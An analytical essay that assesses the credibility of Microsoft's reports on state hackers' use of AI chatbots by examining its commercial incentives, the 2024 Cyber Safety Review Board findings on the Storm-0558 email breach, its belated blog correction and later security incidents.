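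Microsoft sells security software and rents out AI models, so it gains when people worry about attacks but also when they believe the models are safe. Charlie Bell, then its security chief, told investors that the problem of cybercrime was "not getting smaller; it's getting larger", as a reason to think well of the security business. If Microsoft had reported that ChatGPT was helping Russia carry out serious attacks, it might have sold more security software but frightened customers away from its much larger AI business.

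The February post played down the danger, which suits Microsoft better as an owner of AI models than as a seller of security tools. This counts against the simple version of McGraw's complaint, that Microsoft exaggerates a threat to sell protection against it, but doesn't show that the findings are true. Critics can attribute the post's calm tone to a wish to protect AI, just as they could have attributed an alarming tone to a wish to sell security. Because Microsoft had a motive for either result, its motives are a good reason to check the findings but not evidence of whether they are accurate.

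The critics also had commercial interests, though that doesn't make their claims false. Yoran's company, Tenable, competes with Microsoft, and all four experts whom CPO Magazine quoted worked for security companies. Mark Campbell of Cigent recommended "advanced endpoint security solutions", advice that suits a security vendor. Joseph Thacker of AppOmni did less to promote security products. He thought that LLMs had made little noticeable difference to hackers who could already write their own malware, but warned that a group with a truly new method might have gone undetected.

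Other security companies would need indicators to check Microsoft's attribution. Indicators are technical traces, such as server addresses and account names, that connect activity with a group. The February post includes labels for the hackers' methods but no indicators. An independent reviewer would need to see the prompts and answers, or a sample that Microsoft did not choose, to check Microsoft's descriptions of what the hackers asked.

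OpenAI could do some of this checking, because Microsoft gave it information about the groups and OpenAI could examine its own users' accounts. That makes invention very unlikely. OpenAI's check is a weaker safeguard against slanted reporting, since OpenAI was Microsoft's business partner and had its own reputation to protect.

Wider access to the data would also make the privacy problem worse, because more strangers would read suspected hackers' chatbot sessions, and some suspects will turn out to be innocent. A reasonable compromise would be to let a few vetted academics read sessions from accounts the companies have already closed, under a duty of confidentiality. This would also avoid publishing details that could help hackers work out how Microsoft found them.

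### The sales pitch in 2026

No critic as prominent as McGraw seems to have made the same complaint about Microsoft's 2026 reports, although those reports support it more strongly. *AI as tradecraft* (2026) presents restrained findings, followed by a long section of advice in which Microsoft recommends at least nine of its own products and services. Some of the advice is useful to people who already pay for these products, such as the names of the alerts that a North Korean IT worker might set off. Other advice is useful to anyone, including using a free tool to spot faked photographs and watching for a face on video that glitches when something passes in front of it.

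Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) is more alarming. Microsoft reported that 54% of people clicked on links in phishing campaigns that used AI, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns, and called this "a 450% increase". An increase from 12% to 54% is actually 350%. Even the corrected number is hard to interpret, because the post doesn't explain how Microsoft measured the rates or whether the campaigns had similar targets. Microsoft also wrote that the barrier to sophisticated attacks had "collapsed", and that its own ability to observe and act at scale was "the differentiation that matters". Suspicion of a sales motive is useful here because it prompts readers to check the figures.

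In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) urged organisations to "defend with AI", but it also wrote that those in the best position would not necessarily have the most advanced tools. This suggests that selling such tools was not its only aim. Microsoft does have advanced tools to sell, however. In July 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors about Project Perception, a team of AI agents that simulate attacks, investigate threats and help fix problems. Microsoft expects to charge for it by use, so its income will grow with the amount of investigating that customers think they need.

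At the end of the March post, Microsoft refers readers to additional evidence in further reports on the hackers and their techniques, which are available only to customers who pay for a licence for one of its Defender security products. Microsoft had already faced criticism in 2023 for charging extra for the security logs that helped a customer discover a break-in at Microsoft.

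## Microsoft's own security record and the 2024 review board report

The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered that Chinese state hackers were reading its officials' email on Microsoft's servers. On 2 April 2024, seven weeks after Microsoft and OpenAI announced their AI findings, the Department of Homeland Security released a severely critical report on the break-in by the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a US government board that reviewed major cyber incidents. Of the twelve members who took part in this review, the board's third, eight were officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), and four were private experts.

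In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board examined how well Microsoft kept state hackers out of its own systems and how accurately it told the public what had gone wrong. The review does not cover AI or the February 2024 reports, so it bears on those reports only indirectly.

### How the hackers got in

When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that shows they have logged in. Their browser sends the token with each request, so they don't have to type their password every time. The service uses a secret signing key to mark its tokens as genuine. Anyone who obtains the key can forge tokens and get in without a password.

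Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a China-linked group active since about 2000, had one of these keys. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. Providers replace, or "rotate", signing keys so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts, but staff still rotated the consumer keys by hand, and did so infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys. It had no system to warn staff about old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

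A consumer key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But in 2018 Microsoft set up a shared system where applications could look up the keys for both consumer and business accounts, and in 2022 it moved its business email to that system. The email developers assumed that a shared software library would check which kind of account a key was for, but it checked only that the signature was genuine. Microsoft's business mail servers therefore accepted passes signed with the consumer key, and Storm-0558 could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, anywhere in the world.

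The group chose its targets selectively, reading mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, around the time of Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May 2023, but the board heard that it might have begun earlier, since logs were usually kept for only 30 days.

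### The logs that cost extra

On 15 June 2023 the State Department's security staff noticed something odd in their mail systems. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule analysed MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. Microsoft provided this log only to customers who paid for premium logging, which the State Department had done but few, if any, of the other victims had.

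Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into people's devices. The company took ten days to discover that the hackers were using tokens signed with its own key.

Victims without the premium licence had trouble finding out what they had lost. Microsoft turned on the extra logging for the Commerce Department after warning it on 23 June, but could not supply the same records for earlier weeks because it had never collected them. Microsoft's first reports dated the theft of Commerce data to 21 June, but logs it provided later showed that the hackers had had access since 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims had no enhanced logs either.

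Free logs alone would probably not have exposed the hackers sooner. The State Department's analysts had three years' experience tracking unusual mailbox access, their detection rule had raised false alarms before, and the board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail. But the logs would have helped the other victims work out afterwards which messages the hackers had read.

By the time the board reported, Microsoft had stopped charging extra for this kind of logging. The board wanted all cloud providers to provide it at no extra charge and to keep at least six months of records showing every access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider.

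### The board's verdict

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and should never have occurred. It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Avoiding any one of several errors would have changed the outcome. If Microsoft had kept rotating its consumer keys, the stolen one would have been useless by 2023. The State and Commerce departments would have been safe if the mail servers had checked the key's type. Microsoft could also have caught the hackers itself by looking for tokens that its systems had not issued.

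The board compared Microsoft with its rivals to answer the possible defence that no company can reliably keep out a well-resourced state. Google, for example, records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching entry. Google redesigned its systems after Operation Aurora, a Chinese campaign in 2009 that investigators have linked to Storm-0558. The board recommended eight technical safeguards and found each in use at one or more major providers.

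Google, Amazon and Oracle, which compete with Microsoft, described their own systems to the board, so the comparison may be biased in their favor. The account of the break-in is harder to dismiss for that reason, because much of it came from Microsoft, which the board thanked for its full cooperation.

The board made 25 recommendations. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific dates, and to hold the company's leaders to it. It also suggested that Microsoft consider pausing new cloud features until security had improved substantially. Bill Gates had told all staff in a 2002 email to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted, and the board thought the company had drifted from that principle.

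### The explanation Microsoft left uncorrected

The board's most important finding for judging how far to trust Microsoft's publications concerns one of the company's blog posts. *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, published on 6 September 2023, explained how the hackers had probably obtained the key.

According to the post, the system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and left a "crash dump", a snapshot of the program at the time it failed. Crash dumps should not include secrets, but a software fault had let the key into this one. Staff, unaware of the key, had moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Storm-0558 had then taken over the account of an engineer with access to that environment. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called this account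 of it only the "most probable mechanism", but it presented the key's presence in the crash dump as something its investigators had found.

Many security specialists were impressed. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, who called the post "top notch" and said it had "reset the bar" for openness about incidents. In *Storm-0558 Update*, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz applauded Microsoft's transparency but thought the post raised as many questions as it answered. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* repeated the crash-dump story as fact, and the site later added a note about the correction.

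Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key and had only worked out that such a sequence of events was technically possible. In November 2023 it told the board that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, but had not yet decided whether to update it. The board kept asking. Microsoft argued at one point that the errors were "not material", and at another that explaining its thinking about a correction would reveal privileged legal advice. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, more than six months after publishing it, as the board was finishing its review.

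Microsoft made the correction in an addendum at the top of the original page, acknowledging that it had not found a dump containing the key. It also withdrew its explanation of how the software fault had let the key into the dump. The original post had described moving the dump as consistent with standard procedure, but Microsoft now said it had meant only that the rules at the time did not forbid the move. It still thought the most likely explanation was that the key had escaped through mistakes of this general kind and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account.

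That theory may be right, but the board rejected the idea that the errors were immaterial. In the September post, Microsoft repeatedly assured readers that it had corrected the faults that let the key leak. If Microsoft did not know how the key had leaked, it could not know that it had fixed the problem or that the hackers had not taken other keys. Customers were judging the safety of their data based on an explanation that Microsoft knew to be unsupported.

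When Microsoft published its AI findings in a February 2024 post, the faulty explanation was still online, and the company had known about the error for more than two months.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft began its main response, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the review board reported. It is a company-wide programme to improve the security of Microsoft's own systems and products. The review board knew about it and wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee it closely.

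In January 2024, soon after the programme started and less than four weeks before the AI findings, Microsoft disclosed another break-in. A group it calls Midnight Blizzard had accessed highly sensitive corporate email accounts. The US government attributes this group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It is separate from Forest Blizzard, the military intelligence unit in the February 2024 reports. In March Microsoft added that the hackers had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems. The incident was outside the scope of the board's review, but the board took it as a sign that Microsoft had not yet given security the priority it needed.

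Rob Joyce, who took part in the review as the NSA's director of cybersecurity, was more encouraging a few days after the report came out. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) repeated the finding that Microsoft had neglected security, but wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by the company to replace outdated technology and strengthen its foundations.

More than two years later, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a July summary of progress, reported that phishing-resistant login methods protected 99.97% of the combinations of users and devices at the company. Microsoft had also removed 1.4 million unused apps and revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources. These steps are useful because forgotten apps and exposed systems give hackers ways in. But strong logins would not have stopped Storm-0558, which bypassed the login. The report also describes new hardware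 for protecting cryptographic keys, which is closer to what the board had asked for.

The programme is unfinished by Microsoft's own count. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* gives the number of objectives in the previous report, from November 2025, as 28. If that total has not changed, ten objectives are in none of the three groups. Company leaders nevertheless said they were seeing results, according to Geller's *Accountability, oversight and AI* (2026).

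### Criticism since the board's report

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who had requested the board's review, asked the Federal Trade Commission in September 2025 to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence" (Wyden, 2025). His letter was mostly about a ransomware attack on Ascension, a large American hospital group. It also mentioned reports that in July 2025 Chinese government-linked hackers had exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to steal sensitive files from US agencies and companies.

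In February 2024 an Ascension contractor clicked on a malicious link in Bing's search results and infected a laptop. The hackers used a technique called Kerberoasting to move from the laptop to the server that managed the company's user accounts. Someone who controls any computer on a network can ask this kind of server for data encrypted with a privileged account's password, then guess the password offline. Guessing is easier if the server uses RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s that Windows still supported by default. The hackers spread ransomware to thousands of computers and stole data on 5.6 million patients.

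Wyden's staff had urged Microsoft in July 2024 to warn its customers. That October, the company published advice and promised an update to disable RC4, but eleven months later it had not released the update. Wyden also complained that Microsoft had published the advice on a Friday afternoon, as a highly technical post in an obscure part of its website.

Microsoft replied that RC4 accounted for less than 0.1% of traffic and that switching it off completely could disrupt customers' systems, according to App Developer Magazine's *Push for FTC to Investigate Microsoft*. The company told Johnson of CyberScoop that it would start disabling RC4 by default in early 2026. The low share of traffic is a poor defence, because an attacker who can ask for RC4 doesn't need anyone else to use it. Microsoft's concern about disruption is more reasonable, since old equipment in a hospital may depend on old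 encryption.

The FTC acknowledged the letter and declined to comment further. It was already investigating Microsoft on antitrust grounds, and Fortune (2024) reported that the inquiry covered security products and AI as well as cloud computing. The agency was questioning Microsoft's competitors in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The inquiry is about whether Microsoft illegally monopolises markets, so it is not an official finding that the company's security is poor.

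In March 2026 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, published internal government criticism of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. Reviewers at FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, had spent years asking for diagrams of how the system encrypts data travelling between servers. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. In late 2024 the reviewers wrote that poor documentation left them with a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the product anyway, largely because agencies across Washington were already using it.

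Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams. The reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether the system was secure, which is different from finding it insecure. Schneier (2026) drew attention to the investigation in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*, whose title goes further than their complaint.

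In the latest and smaller incident, Microsoft confirmed in November 2026 that attackers had exploited a flaw in Entra Connect Health, a service for monitoring login systems. They could read administrators' email addresses and basic details about customer organisations. Okunytė (2026) noted in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* that this information could help with phishing. Faisal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* that Microsoft had introduced the flaw on 23 July, discovered it on 9 November and fixed it ten days later.

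### What the record means for the AI findings

Microsoft's best-known critics have mostly discussed its security record separately from its reports on hackers' AI use. Schneier complained about the monitoring of chatbots in February 2024 and wrote about the board's findings in a separate post in April, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). Wyden connected Microsoft's security failures with its security sales, comparing the company to "an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims". McGraw similarly complained that the company sells defences against a problem it helps to create, but Wyden's letter was about Windows and Microsoft's cloud, not AI.

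Microsoft's security failures are a weak reason to reject its evidence about the five hacking groups, because a company can fail to keep hackers out and still be right about who they are and what they do. The board criticized Microsoft's security but relied on the company for much of its profile of another group, Storm-0558. The FBI also told the board that Microsoft had been critically important in identifying the targets and working out how the hackers had got in.

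The failures are another reason to doubt that the February findings were complete, because in 2023 Microsoft missed hackers in its own email service for about a month, until a customer alerted it.

The late correction bears more directly on Microsoft's candour, but in September 2023 the company was explaining an embarrassing failure of its own and had an obvious interest in closing the matter. It had less to hide in the February post about what Russian or Iranian hackers had typed into a chatbot. Microsoft was also more careful there about what it had inferred. It offered its explanation of Forest Blizzard's satellite questions only as a possibility, whereas in September it had presented a theory as a finding.

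Still, Microsoft has left a post online uncorrected for months after learning that it was wrong, so the lack of a correction is little evidence that a post is accurate. The board learned of the error because it could question Microsoft privately and request written answers, which ordinary readers of the February 2024 reports could not do.

Microsoft's record matters most to organisations deciding whether to buy its security products. Copilot for Security is separate from the system that signs login tokens, and may work well. But a customer who uses Microsoft for email, logins and security monitoring depends on one company both to run the systems and to notice when they fail. Victims in 2023 could not have prevented the token forgeries with better passwords or another Microsoft product, because the stolen key and the faulty check were both in Microsoft's own systems. The State Department discovered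 the hackers through a Microsoft log, using an alert rule that its own analysts had written.
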